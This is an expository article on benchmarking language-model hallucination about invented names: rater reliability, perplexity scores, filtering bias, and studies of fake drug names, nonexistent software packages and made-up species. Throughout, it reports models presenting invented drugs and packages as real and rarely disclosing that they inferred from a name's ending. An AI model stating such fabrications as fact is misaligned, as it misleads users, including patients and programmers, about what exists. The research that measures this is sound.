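*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a real case in which two examiners gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 53 of 60 eyes (88%). Kappa was only 0.18 because both examiners answered "yes" for 52 of those eyes. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends checking agreement in each category separately.

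Jung and Gonen published kappa without the raw agreement, so either reading could be right. In both cases, the ratings are a poor guide to whether "convulorrhea" is more plausible than "levamisole dermatitis", because the two raters did not reliably distinguish better terms from worse ones. The low kappa also undermines the comparison with real terms, because if the scores are mostly noise, they could hide a real difference between invented and real terms.

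More raters would make the average rating more reliable even if they disagreed just as much. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, reanalysed two experiments with 60 Italian speakers each. Participants chose which of two options was closer in meaning to a target. The options were nonce words in one experiment, and the target was a nonce word in the other. Participants split roughly 70 to 30 on a typical item. But when Chen and colleagues divided each group into random halves, the two halves' average answers matched closely, and the estimated reliability for the whole group was 0.85 in one experiment and 0.90 in the other.

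The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with the number of raters, gives a reliability of only 0.16 to 0.23 for two participants like these and about 0.5 to 0.6 for ten. Plausibility studies may need fewer people than these figures suggest, because a five-point rating carries more information than a choice between two options, but they still need more than two.

### Language models as raters

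A language model can rate thousands of names in an afternoon. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate 3,000 invented names, such as "Dalete Systems", "Tedoso Hall" and the star "Bolo-03459". They used the ratings to check a theory about the questions rather than the names.

The theory concerns relations such as the one between a landmark and its country. Inside a model, the landmark and the country are each represented by a long list of numbers. For each relation, Lu and colleagues fitted a single formula that turns the subject's numbers $\mathbf{s}$ into an estimate of the answer's numbers:

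$$\hat{\mathbf{o}} = W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

They then tested the formula on real pairs it had not been fitted to, and measured how much closer it came to the right answer than the subject's own numbers did. A relation is called linear if the formula works well for it. The relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94, and the relation between a company and its chief executive scored 0.62. Lu and colleagues suspected that a model can apply something like the formula to any subject, real or not, and so can always produce a country for Tedoso Hall.

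The researchers tested four open models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 15 relations with 200 invented names each. In every model, fabrication was more common for more linear relations, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. When the models were told to answer in a short phrase, their average fabrication rates ranged from 20.5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 87.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Without that instruction, no model exceeded 37.8%, and when the models were told to say "I don't know" if they did not know, none exceeded 3.9%.

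The linear relations may have had more convincing names. For example, an invented hall is more believable than an invented superhero, because a hall could be anywhere. To check this, Lu and colleagues had Gemini give each name five scores from 1 to 5, without a web search or access to any model's answers. They averaged the scores for each relation and controlled for them one at a time.

| Score | Lowest and highest average for a relation | Correlation of linearity with fabrication after controlling for the score |
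|---|---|---|
| Seems to name an entity | 3.80–5.00 | 0.695 |
| Looks like a nonce word | 1.52–3.67 | 0.678 |
| Looks like a real-world name | 3.30–4.99 | 0.669 |
| Looks fictional | 1.15–4.95 | 0.691 |
| Fits its type | 3.91–5.00 | 0.692 |

The last column holds partial correlations, which measure how linearity and the fabrication rate correlate after removing what the score predicts of each. They remain high, so differences in how real the names looked, at least to Gemini, don't explain the link. A stronger rival explanation is that linear relations tend to have few possible answers, such as the seven continents, which makes guessing easy. When Lu and colleagues controlled for the effective number of answers, linearity no longer had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.088).

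The 0.695 correlation is between linearity and fabrication, with plausibility held fixed. Lu and colleagues do not report how the plausibility scores themselves relate to fabrication, and their design is poorly suited to answering that question. They average over 200 names, which leaves only 15 values for each score and hides any difference between a convincing company name and an unconvincing one.

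Lu and colleagues had people check a sample of 200 of Gemini's verdicts on whether a reply was a fabrication, and the human verdicts matched all of them. Lu and colleagues report no such check of the five scores for names. One would be useful because, in another study, models were poor at predicting people's choices between nonce words. Chen and colleagues gave the Italian word choices to five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. When both options were nonce words, the models agreed with individual participants 48.5% to 58.8% of the time, and only one result, from an Italian model called Minerva, was significantly better than chance. fastText, a much simpler program that represents a word by its short letter sequences, reached 66.3%, which is close to the maximum because the participants themselves split about 70 to 30.

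The models did better when the options were real words, with a best result of 59.7%. Telling them to answer as a native speaker made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues think the way models split text may partly explain these results. GPT-4o divides the nonce word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which keeps a real Italian ending, but breaks "silargloipe" into four pieces that mean nothing to an Italian reader.

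Judging similarity of meaning is a different task from judging plausibility, and newer models may do better at both. But a model that fails to identify the meaning Italian speakers hear in "mavinchi" may not reliably rate whether "Staakess" sounds like a city. Its ratings need to be checked against people's ratings before replacing them.

### Scores computed from the name

A tester can also score nonce words without asking people to rate them, by using the Markov chain that generates the words to compute their probabilities. In the chain built from Lima, Milan, Turin and Tunis, "Turima" has a probability of 1/64 and "Turin" 1/24. Longer names get lower probabilities merely because they have more steps, so a fair comparison needs an average per step.

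Perplexity is one such average. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure how predictable a text is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of $k$ corresponds to choosing between $k$ equally likely tokens at each step. With letters as the tokens and the end of the name as a final step, "Turima" has a perplexity of $64^{1/7} \approx 1.81$ and "Turin" has one of $24^{1/6} \approx 1.70$. By this measure, the invented name is nearly as typical of a city as the real one. Both figures are low because a chain built from four names allows few letters at each step.

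Letter probabilities measure spelling, and also fit to the category if the source list contains only names of that category. They are no use for "Hama Battle of Fort", in which every word is well spelt. For this, a tester can use a language model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives each token. Perplexity is based on the average surprisal. Suppose a model gives two versions of the name these probabilities:

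| Step | Battle of Fort Hama | Hama Battle of Fort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Battle: 1/1,000 | Hama: 1/100,000 |
| 2 | of: 1/2 | Battle: 1/2,000 |
| 3 | Fort: 1/50 | of: 1/2 |
| 4 | Hama: 1/10,000 | Fort: 1/50 |
| 5 | (end): 1/2 | (end): 1/1,000 |
| Perplexity | 72 | 457 |

The scrambled name has about six times the perplexity of the unscrambled one. Without the last step, the figures would be 178 and 376, a much smaller difference, because the worst fault of "Hama Battle of Fort" is that it ends where the fort's name should be.

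Surprisal is an imperfect measure of plausibility, though. "Purple vegetable" would have very low surprisal without being a plausible name, and a real village that few people have written about would have high surprisal. A tester should therefore compare the surprisal of invented names with that of rare real ones, and compute both with a model that is not being tested.

The third measure is distance to the nearest real name. Levenshtein distance counts the single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "Turima" is two steps from "Turin", and "candigemia" is one step from "candidemia". Closer is not always better, because a model may treat the name as a typing error and correct it.

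A fixed similarity cut-off is lenient towards short names and strict towards long ones, so a tester should also set a minimum number of changed letters. Lu and colleagues searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for their invented names and flagged near matches with a similarity ratio above 0.93, which caught "Captain Kasi" because it resembles "Captain Käsig". The ratio is usually twice the number of matching letters divided by the total number of letters in both names. Ignoring spaces and accents, the two captains score 22/23, or 0.96. Without the shared word "Captain", they would score 8/9, or 0.89, and "Kasi" would pass the check. The invented disease "candigemia" would also pass, since it scores 18/20, or 0.90, against "candidemia".

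### Dropping the names that a model gets wrong

Researchers often use ratings to remove unsuitable names, which can bias the remaining set. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) document an example from October 2026 unusually well. They were studying how to train a model to believe in one invented company without making it credulous about everything else. To measure credulity, they assembled entities that were real (penicillin), fictional (the Millennium Falcon) or made up for the study (Orrenhaus Labs).

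Nutter and colleagues asked two models questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?" and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They kept an entity only if the model, before any further training, gave the correct answer a probability above 50%. Qwen3-14B classified all 156 candidates correctly. Llama 3.3 70B misclassified five, so they dropped those. Four of the five were made-up, which left 47 made-up entities.

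This filter is defensible for their purpose, because they wanted to see how far training moved a model from a clean starting point. In a fabrication test, it would discard the very names that the model took to be real. Llama treated 4 of 51 made-up entities as real, or about 8%. With those four removed, its error rate on the remaining 47 is zero by construction. Another model that treated four other names as real would keep all its errors and look worse.

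Nutter and colleagues chose their questions in a similar way. They kept a wording only if the models, before training, separated real from made-up entities by more than 50 percentage points, which left 7 of 15 wordings. Like the filter on names, this makes the models look better at telling the two apart than they would on new names and questions.

Filters can also bias the result in the other direction, toward more fabrication, as with the package names chosen because models had already invented them. A tester can safely drop a name if a search shows that it belongs to something real, or if people who have not seen any replies find it garbled. Dropping a name because of a tested model's answer biases the result.

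### What a rating study should report

None of the published sets of invented names described here comes with all of the following, though providing them would take little work compared with running the test.

1. A separate score for each property. "Could this be the name of a bacterium?" and "Does this name one particular thing?" are easier to answer consistently than "How plausible is this?". Familiar parts need no raters, only a dictionary or a register that suits the names.
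2. As many rare real names as invented ones, mixed together so that the raters don't know which are which. Raters should mark any name they recognise, since knowing that a thing exists will raise its score.
3. The number of raters and what they know about the field. Ten is a sensible minimum for a first attempt. Medical terms need some raters with medical training, because a layperson and a doctor will find different names odd.
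4. The raw agreement and the distribution of scores alongside kappa, and the reliability of the averages.
5. The smallest difference that would matter, fixed before anyone sees the ratings, and a confidence interval for the gap between invented and real names.
6. For ratings by a language model, the model's name and date, the exact prompt, and its agreement with people on a sample of the same names.
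7. A file with one row for each candidate, giving its ratings, its perplexity and the model that produced it, and the nearest real name. Rejected candidates belong in the file too, with the reason for each rejection, so that others can put them back and see whether the fabrication rate changes.

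## Invented drug names with real and meaningless endings

Changing one part of a name and keeping the rest can show which part a model responds to, which a rating of the whole name can't. Kaijie Mo of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues used this method on drug names in *What's in a Name?*, the June 2026 study whose traced answers showed models giving fictitious drugs the properties of real ones. Drug names suit it because many of their endings have an official meaning.

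### Endings with an official meaning

Ampicillin, amoxicillin and oxacillin are all penicillins. The World Health Organization (WHO) gives each medicinal substance a generic name that nobody owns, and it includes a common part in the names of related substances so that doctors and pharmacists can recognise the group. WHO calls this common part, here "-cillin", the "stem". Mo and colleagues instead call "ampi-" the stem of "ampicillin" and "-cillin" the affix.

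WHO has published more than 8,000 generic names, so many of these endings appear repeatedly in a model's training data, each with the same kind of drug. A 2009 WHO guide lists the exceptions under each ending, both the drugs that use it contrary to its definition and the related drugs that lack it.

### Three versions of each name

Mo and colleagues started from the American Medical Association's list of 655 affixes, which gives an example drug and a definition for each. They dropped two drugs with irregular names and invented two versions of each of the other 653.

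| Version | Stem | Ending | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real drug | Real | Real | ampicillin |
| Fake drug | Nonce | Real | dimicillin |
| Nonce word | Nonce | Nonce | dimiglimto |

The nonce stems appear in neither Wikipedia nor the Merriam-Webster dictionary, and each nonce part is the same length as the part it replaces. The researchers also searched Google for every fake drug and found no medicine with exactly that spelling in the first ten results. The search did not rule out similar names. Dimicillin, for example, is one letter away from Dimocillin, an old brand name for the antibiotic methicillin.

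Dimicillin and dimiglimto differ only in their endings, so if a model accepts dimicillin more readily, the ending is responsible. The model may associate "-cillin" with penicillins, or it may respond only to dimicillin's closer resemblance to a drug name.

### Two kinds of question

A multiple-choice task separates these possibilities. The question is "What is dimicillin?", and the options are the definition that goes with "-cillin", the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". A model that assumed dimicillin was a drug but ignored its ending would spread its choices over all three definitions.

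In the open task, the model answers in its own words whether the drug is effective for a condition, such as a bacterial infection. GPT-5 mini wrote these questions for the real drugs, and the researchers then substituted the invented names. Because the question includes the condition the drug is supposed to treat, a model that calls dimicillin an antibiotic could have taken the idea from the question. The comparison with dimiglimto is still fair because it gets the same question.

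Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, judged whether each open reply treated the drug as real. On 300 replies that two people had also labelled, its accuracy was 92.3%, its precision 95% and its recall 84%. If precision and recall refer to "yes" verdicts, they are consistent with 101 such verdicts from the model and 114 from the people, so the published rates may be slightly too low.

The ten models date from 2024 to early 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. Seven are general models: Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and two versions of OLMo 3 7B, one of which reasons at length before it answers. The three medical models are Google's MedGemma 1.5 4B and two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B with further medical training, HuatuoGPT-o1 7B and Meditron3 7B.

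### More acceptance with a real ending

In both tasks, a real ending made the models more likely to accept an invented drug. Mo and colleagues break down the results of three models by type of drug. Averaged over all 653 names, the rates are:

| Model | Open task: real drug treated as real | Open task: fake drug treated as real | Multiple choice: definition chosen for real drug | Multiple choice: definition chosen for fake drug |
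|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 55% | 39% | 43% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 36% | 54% | 25% |
| Meditron3 7B | 86% | 71% | 63% | 33% |

OLMo and Qwen have similar fabrication rates in the open task, but Qwen is much better at telling real drugs from fake ones. OLMo treated only 55% of the real drugs as real, so it rejects some fake drugs because it tends to reject drug names in general.

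Medical training seems to have made the problem worse. Meditron3 accepted 12 percentage points more of the real drugs as real than Qwen did, but also 35 points more of the fake ones. Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT also often accepted the nonce words as medicines. This kind of error doesn't require a familiar ending. In *Drug or Pokémon?*, Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that language models mistook Pokémon names in medication lists for real drugs.

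A model that knew the drugs were fake would choose "non-existent drug" every time and score zero on the multiple-choice questions. The rates for fake drugs look low only in comparison with the 25% that random guessing among four options would give. The effect in this task was stronger in the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and the two Gemini models, than in the 7B models, probably because a model has to know what an ending means to be misled by it.

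### Tablecillin, bare questions and reasoning

Mo and colleagues also attached real drug endings to everyday words, which gave names like "tablecillin". Models still tended to treat these names as medicines and made up properties for them. Meditron3 did this the most, and the reasoning version of OLMo did it the least.

The same two models were at the extremes when the question was only "What is dimicillin?", with no options and no mention of a disease. Models still described fake drugs as real, so the open task's leading question can't be the only cause.

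When asked to think through the evidence before answering, the models chose "non-existent drug" more often and were less likely to call a fake drug effective. They also rejected slightly more real drugs, so part of the improvement came from greater caution about every name.

### Ten stems for each ending

A model may accept "dimicillin" because of the ending "-cillin" or because of something incidental about "dimi-". To check, the researchers combined each ending with ten made-up stems and tested OLMo 3 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B on all the resulting names.

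For the multiple-choice task, they subtracted the probability of the most probable wrong option from the probability of the ending's definition. They counted "non-existent drug" as wrong, although it is the true answer. They called an ending stable if this margin, averaged over the ten stems, exceeded zero by more than one standard deviation. In the open task, the average probability of "yes" had to exceed 0.5 by more than one standard deviation.

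The study's main text reports that few endings are stable, but an appendix describes stable endings as widespread in OLMo. Other figures in the study support the main text, at least for multiple choice. For fake drugs, the definition was the most probable option only about 33% of the time in OLMo and 41% in Qwen, so most endings are unlikely to be stable.

Many of the most reliable endings belong to cancer drugs that block one particular protein, such as PARP or MEK, so their meanings are narrow. If a tester made only one fake drug per ending, the measured rate would depend heavily on which endings and stems they happened to choose, so using several stems per ending is worth the extra questions.

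### Dividing the credit between stem and ending

The fake drugs show that an ending can be enough to get a description from a model, but not how far models rely on endings when the drug is real. To measure that, Mo and colleagues added a fourth version of each name, with the real stem and a nonce ending. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer that accepted each version, which was the definition in the multiple-choice task and "yes" in the open task.

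Suppose the probabilities for one drug are as follows. The letters stand for real (R) and nonce (N), with the stem first.

| Version | Example | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| RR | ampicillin | 0.9 |
| NR | dimicillin | 0.7 |
| RN | ampiglimto | 0.3 |
| NN | dimiglimto | 0.2 |

The total signal is the difference between the real drug and the nonce word, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Three scores divide it up:

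$$\text{affix score} = \frac{p(NR) - p(NN)}{p(RR) - p(NN)} = \frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.71$$

$$\text{stem score} = \frac{p(RN) - p(NN)}{p(RR) - p(NN)} = \frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.14$$

$$\text{holistic score} = \frac{p(RR) - p(NR) - p(RN) + p(NN)}{p(RR) - p(NN)} = \frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.14$$

Dimiglimto has a probability of 0.2. Adding the real ending raises it by 0.5, and adding the real stem raises it by 0.1. If these effects simply added up, ampicillin would reach 0.8, but it reaches 0.9. The holistic score is this extra 0.1, which appears only when the right stem and ending occur together. It is the best sign in the data that the model has information about ampicillin itself.

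The three scores add up to 1, apart from rounding, but a single score can be negative or greater than 1. For antazoline, an antihistamine, OLMo had an affix score of 2.27 and a holistic score of −1.52 in the open task. Invented names ending in "-azoline" therefore raised the probability of "yes" more than twice as much as the real drug's name did.

The researchers repeated the calculation with ten sets of nonce parts for each drug and averaged the scores. Dividing by a total near zero would give erratic results, so they put a drug in a "no signal" group unless its average total exceeded 0.1 by more than one standard deviation. They classified each remaining drug by its highest score if that score was at least 0.1 above the next highest.

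### Real drugs that models know by their endings

| Model and task | Mainly the ending | Mainly the whole name | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, multiple choice | 18% | 18% | 59% |
| OLMo, open | 12% | 26% | 51% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 32% | 24% | 38% |
| Qwen, open | 17% | 29% | 40% |
| Meditron3, multiple choice | 31% | 23% | 37% |
| Meditron3, open | 6% | 15% | 73% |

The ending mattered most for a substantial minority of drugs, most often when the model only had to pick a definition. For the others, either the stem mattered most or no part of the name clearly did. In the open task, the whole name mattered more for all three models.

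The "no signal" group is harder to interpret. In *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, takes it as a sign that the model knows little about those drugs. This fits OLMo in the multiple-choice task, where it chose the right definition for only 21% of them. It doesn't fit Meditron3 in the open task, where there was so little signal because the model said "yes" to almost any string, real or not, leaving no difference for the scores to divide.

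The ending of a real drug's name was often a good guide to its class. OLMo picked the right definition for 74% of drugs when it relied on the ending, compared with 76% when it relied on the whole name, and Qwen did about equally well either way. But patients need to know more than a drug's class. OLMo described antazoline as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is true of naphazoline. Both antihistamines and drugs like naphazoline can have the ending these two names share, so the model could not have determined from the ending alone which kind of drug antazoline was.

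When asked about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, OLMo wrongly gave it the targets and trial results of other drugs ending in "-ciclib". It also called the drug ABT-199, which is the code name of venetoclax, a leukaemia drug with a different ending. Similar names therefore explain only some of the false details.

Ai2 also reports that OLMo relied more on endings for drugs that were rarer in its training data, though a drug's frequency correlated only weakly with its affix score. The correlation was −0.21 in the multiple-choice task and −0.06 in the open task, where it was not statistically significant. The holistic score rose slightly with frequency in both tasks.

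### Where the ending takes effect

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token. Mo and colleagues used activation patching to trace the ending through these lists. They ran the model on dimicillin and saved the lists, then ran it on dimiglimto and replaced one list with its saved counterpart. If this made the model more likely to choose the penicillin definition, the replacement list must have carried information from "-cillin".

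All four versions of a name had to split into the same number of tokens so that the lists would line up. The researchers also required a clear difference between the real drug and the nonce word, so the results apply to names on which the model already showed an effect. These requirements left 168 sets of names covering 56 endings.

In OLMo 3 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patching had its strongest effects at the last token of the drug's name in the early to middle layers (roughly 2 to 10) and at the last token of the whole prompt in later layers. The researchers infer that the model first combines the ending with the rest of the name and later carries the result to the point where it produces an answer. Patching in saved numbers from names with a real stem and a nonce ending had much less effect. In Qwen, the effects were strongest in the same two places.

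*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also traced information about drug groups to early layers, but found it spread over several tokens rather than only in the last one. The two findings are compatible because patching one token at a time shows where the effect is strongest, and the other tokens may still contribute.

OLMo accepts some fake drugs and rejects others with the same ending. To control this, Mo and colleagues trained a program to find a single direction in the model's activations that distinguishes the two groups. When they shifted the activations at layer 8 along this direction, the model chose "non-existent" for 84% of the fake drugs it had firmly accepted. Shifting them the opposite way made it choose the ending's definition for 76% of those it had firmly rejected. Shifting them in a random direction had almost no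 effect.

The researchers steered the model only on fake drugs, so their results don't show that steering would work as a fix. It might also make the model deny that real drugs such as ampicillin exist.

### Is it wrong to read "-cillin" as an antibiotic?

WHO gives drugs shared endings so that people can infer a drug's group from its name. A pharmacist who came across dimicillin would think of penicillins, and it seems unfair to penalize a model for making the same connection. Ai2 accepts that relying on endings isn't necessarily a problem.

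The objection is a good one against the multiple-choice task. No option there means "probably a penicillin, if it exists", so a model that makes a sensible guess looks the same as one that treats the drug as real. The open task can separate the two, because a model can reply that the ending suggests a penicillin but that it has no record of dimicillin. If it instead replies that dimicillin is an effective treatment for a bacterial infection, it is presenting a claim about a nonexistent drug as fact.

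The second reply can't even be inferred from the ending. Many staphylococci produce an enzyme that destroys ampicillin but not oxacillin, so knowing that a drug is a penicillin isn't enough to tell which infections it can treat.

The judge was told to count discussing the name in a medical context as treating the drug as real, which blurs this distinction, so some hedged guesses may appear in the results as fabrication. In a separate check, Mo and colleagues found that among the replies that treated a fake drug as real, 27% from OLMo, 34% from Meditron3 and 2% from Gemini 3 Flash expressed some uncertainty. If those hedged replies were not counted as fabrication, OLMo's fabrication rate would fall from 39% to about 28% and Meditron3's from 71% to about 47%. The remaining replies expressed no uncertainty, so sound but cautious inference can't explain them.

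Hedging also gave users little warning that a drug was fake. OLMo hedged roughly as often for real drugs (28%) as for fake ones, and Gemini 3 Flash and Meditron3 hedged more often for real drugs.

Models also seldom said they were relying on the ending. The researchers took 70 real drugs for which the ending was dominant, made a fake version of each, and asked three models to explain their multiple-choice answers. When the models chose the ending's definition for a fake drug, Meditron3 mentioned the ending in 2 of 42 explanations, Qwen in 8 of 41, and OLMo in 12 of 26. For the real drugs, no model mentioned it more than three times. Users could discount an answer if they knew it was based on the ending, but most of these explanations didn't tell them.

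WHO keeps adding generic names, and some will be newer than a model's training data, so for a name like dimicillin, "I have no record of this drug" is a safer reply than "this drug does not exist". A tester who doesn't want to penalize a model for inferring a drug's class from its ending can count hedged guesses about the class separately.

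## Fabrication rates for more and less realistic names

A real ending such as "-cillin" made models more likely to accept an invented drug. The obvious generalisation is that the more realistic a name looks, the more often models fabricate details about it. A comparison between two groups of invented names supports this claim only if three premises hold:

1. The groups differ in realism and in nothing else that affects the replies.
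2. The fabrication rate is higher for the more realistic group.
3. The replies that count as fabrication are not fair guesses from the words in the name.

If the groups of names also differ in subject, that difference may explain the higher fabrication rate. The scoring may also explain it if fair guesses count as fabrication, because realistic names tend to contain more real information for a model to guess from. Mo and colleagues came close to meeting all three conditions by changing only the endings of their drug names. Other benchmarks cover more subjects, but their groups of names differ in more ways.

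### Gaps between groups of names

The widest gap comes from programming. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that no correct code could satisfy. Some asked for a provably impossible algorithm. Others named a nonexistent package, such as "dotenv-vault-lite", supposedly on npm, the main JavaScript package registry.

Sixteen of the 17 models wrote code that used dotenv-vault-lite. The largest of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 from 2025, supplied an install command, options and a security tip. Across all the models, the fabrication rate was 94% for invented npm packages and 87% for invented Rust packages, but only 14% for misspelled names of real packages.

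Bang and colleagues also found that all 13 models they tested accepted shuffled names of species and medicines more often than names of businesses, events and products that language models had invented. The average acceptance rates were 57.9% for the shuffled names and 24.3% for the invented ones. For GPT-4o, they were 65.89% and 18.74%. The gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Llama 3.1 405B to 59 for Claude 3 Haiku.

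They say the opposite when discussing these results, that rates were generally higher for the model-invented names. This is almost certainly a slip, because the individual rates in the same passage match the lower set of figures, and GPT-4o's rates for the four kinds of shuffled names do average 65.89%.

Jung and Gonen do not compare different types of medical name, but they publish separate rates for each source of names, which makes a comparison possible. One source, a list called UMNSRS, produced single blended words such as "Airsicol" and "Convulorrhea". Another, NCBI-disease, produced combinations of real disease words, such as "hemophilia lymphoma". When the question was what the name meant, all six models fabricated more often for the combinations:

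| Model | Blended words | Combined disease words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.62% | 38.19% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.17% | 69.37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.97% | 22.88% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.63% | 17.90% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.22% | 46.56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.18% | 86.90% |

Chance does not plausibly explain Llama's gap of 30.6 points. With 302 names from UMNSRS and 1,626 from NCBI-disease, the gap's standard error is about 2 points. Many of the names share words, which makes the true standard error somewhat larger, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

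### What else changes with the name

In all three comparisons, models fabricated much more for one group of names than for the other, but it is less clear that realism is what separates the groups.

A misspelled package name is usually only a letter or two away from a real one, so by spelling alone it looks more realistic than an invented name such as "express-fastrouter". But the misspelling also refers to a package that exists. One prompt from Dasu and colleagues misspells "requests", a popular Python package, and a model can answer it well by correcting the spelling. Somebody could cite the same figures for the opposite claim, that the names closest to real ones draw the least fabrication.

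The rate also varied by programming language. It was 63% for invented Python packages, the same as for Go, but 33% for invented Java interfaces. If most of the misspelled names were also Python packages, the fairest comparison would be between 63% and 14%, which is a large gap but much smaller than that between 94% and 14%. Each rate is also based on few names (only 12 for invented npm packages and 10 for Rust ones), so the differences between languages may partly reflect which names the researchers happened to think of.

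Subject is an even bigger problem for the comparison between shuffled and model-invented names. GPT-4o's rates for shuffled medicines and shuffled bacteria differed by 70 percentage points, more than the 47-point gap between the two methods. Claude 3 Sonnet accepted 10.83% of the shuffled medicines, less than the 13.40% of model-invented names it accepted. The choice of subjects could therefore account for the whole gap between the methods. No one rated the two sets for plausibility either, so it is unclear whether *Penapis lusitanica* is a more realistic name for an animal than "Storyhouse" is for a bookshop.

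The type of name also affects how models rank. Bang and colleagues report a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.5897 between the two sets, which means 16 of the 78 pairs of models switch order. Claude 3 Haiku fabricated slightly more often than Qwen 2.5 7B on shuffled names (69.08% against 64.46%) but far less often on model-invented ones (10.43% against 34.24%).

They did make one comparison within a single method, sorting the cities and countries of their invented businesses and events into three bands by how often books mention each place. The main text gives the middle band the lowest fabrication rate, but the appendix gives it the highest. The appendix is probably right, because the researchers suggest that models are least sure of what they know about moderately famous places and so fabricate more. Either way, the rate doesn't rise steadily with fame. The comparison also doesn't isolate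 the effect of place, because each place had its own invented names.

Jung and Gonen's blended words and disease combinations are all medical, but they differ in length and kind. "Convulorrhea" is one word and "hemophilia lymphoma" is two, while "Airsicol" looks like a brand of medicine. The combinations have more familiar parts, but whether they are more realistic overall is debatable, because a haematologist might find "hemophilia lymphoma" odder than a layperson would. The two human raters assessed a sample from all the sources together, so their published scores don't show whether the combinations are more realistic than the blended words.

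Münch and colleagues have a better design for this purpose, because all 200 of their invented names are presented as bacteria and every model gets the same question about each. They tested 57 models from 2023 to 2025 on names made with four recipes, ranging from pairs of English words to half-real Latin names. The models claimed some knowledge of the invented species in 3,835 of 11,399 answers (33.6%), and rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The researchers chart each model's answers by recipe, but they don't report an average rate for any recipe or test for a trend across the four.

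The overall rates still limit how much realism can have mattered. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano accepted 1 name in 200, so its rates for any two recipes differ by at most 2 points. Llama 3.2 3B rejected only 16 names. Even if all 16 were pairs of English words, it would have accepted 34 of the 50 names in that recipe, or 68%, so it usually accepted even obviously unsuitable names like "Amber Field". Realism could have mattered most for models with intermediate rates. A model that accepted half of the names could have accepted every half-real name and no others, or an equal share of each recipe.

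### Fair guesses in the count

A model that explains "hemophilia lymphoma" as a lymphoma in a patient with haemophilia has interpreted two real words sensibly, but Jung and Gonen's judge would count the explanation as fabrication if the model stated it without hedging. "Airsicol" contains much less to interpret, so a model that explains it has to invent nearly everything.

The measured rate for a group of names is the share of replies that are truly fabricated, $f$, plus the share that are fair guesses but score as fabrication, $g$. The gap between groups A and B is then

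$$m_A - m_B = (f_A - f_B) + (g_A - g_B)$$

Only the first difference on the right side of the equation is relevant to the claim about realism. Asking for a detail that can't be inferred from the name, such as a date, brings $g$ close to zero.

Jung and Gonen asked four kinds of question about every name. Averaged over the six models, the rates for the two medical groups are:

| Question | Blended words | Combined disease words | Gap in points |
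|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 22.1% | 47.0% | 25 |
| Existence | 10.1% | 21.8% | 12 |
| Place | 20.4% | 27.8% | 7 |
| Date | 18.3% | 20.8% | 3 |

The gap nearly disappears for dates, as expected if much of it came from reasonable guesses about what the names mean. For two models it reverses. Gemma 3 12B gave dates for 73.84% of the blended words but only 57.75% of the disease combinations. Gemma 2 9B also gave dates for more of the blended words, but the difference was one percentage point, which is too small to be meaningful.

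Dates are an imperfect check because the question may suit one group of names better than the other. A brand of medicine has a launch date, but few people could say when even a real disease "emerged", so a model might decline to date "hemophilia lymphoma" while still treating it as real. The place questions are too easy to answer. One asks where the term is "commonly used", and "in medicine" is a fair answer for almost any name in either group.

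Existence questions give clearer evidence, because a model that calls "hemophilia lymphoma" a real term has accepted it, whether or not it can work out a meaning. This happened about twice as often as with the blended words, though some of those replies may only have meant that people with haemophilia can get lymphoma. Familiar words probably do make models more likely to accept a name, but by less than the 25-point difference on meaning questions suggests.

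The scoring of misspelled packages has a similar effect on the 14%. Dasu and colleagues count a reply as correct if it fixes the spelling and uses the real package. That is reasonable, but it lets a model be right without questioning the request, which isn't possible with an invented package like "dotenv-vault-lite". A model that silently corrected every misspelling and never doubted that a package existed would do very well on misspelled packages and very badly on invented ones.

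A reply also counts as fabrication if the model warns that a package may not exist and then writes code for it anyway. Such replies made up 19% of the fabrications across all 270 requests, but this figure is approximate because the judge and the human labels agreed on the type of fabrication only 67% of the time. Jung and Gonen's judge might have classified some of these replies as abstentions, so the 94% for npm packages is not directly comparable to a rate from their benchmark.

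Reasonable guesses probably also raise the measured fabrication rate for species names. A model that calls *Penapis lusitanica* a bee has made a sound inference from the genus, but the reply may still count as fabrication. A model can infer almost nothing about an invented bookshop except that it sells books. This difference could explain part of the gap between the two sets.

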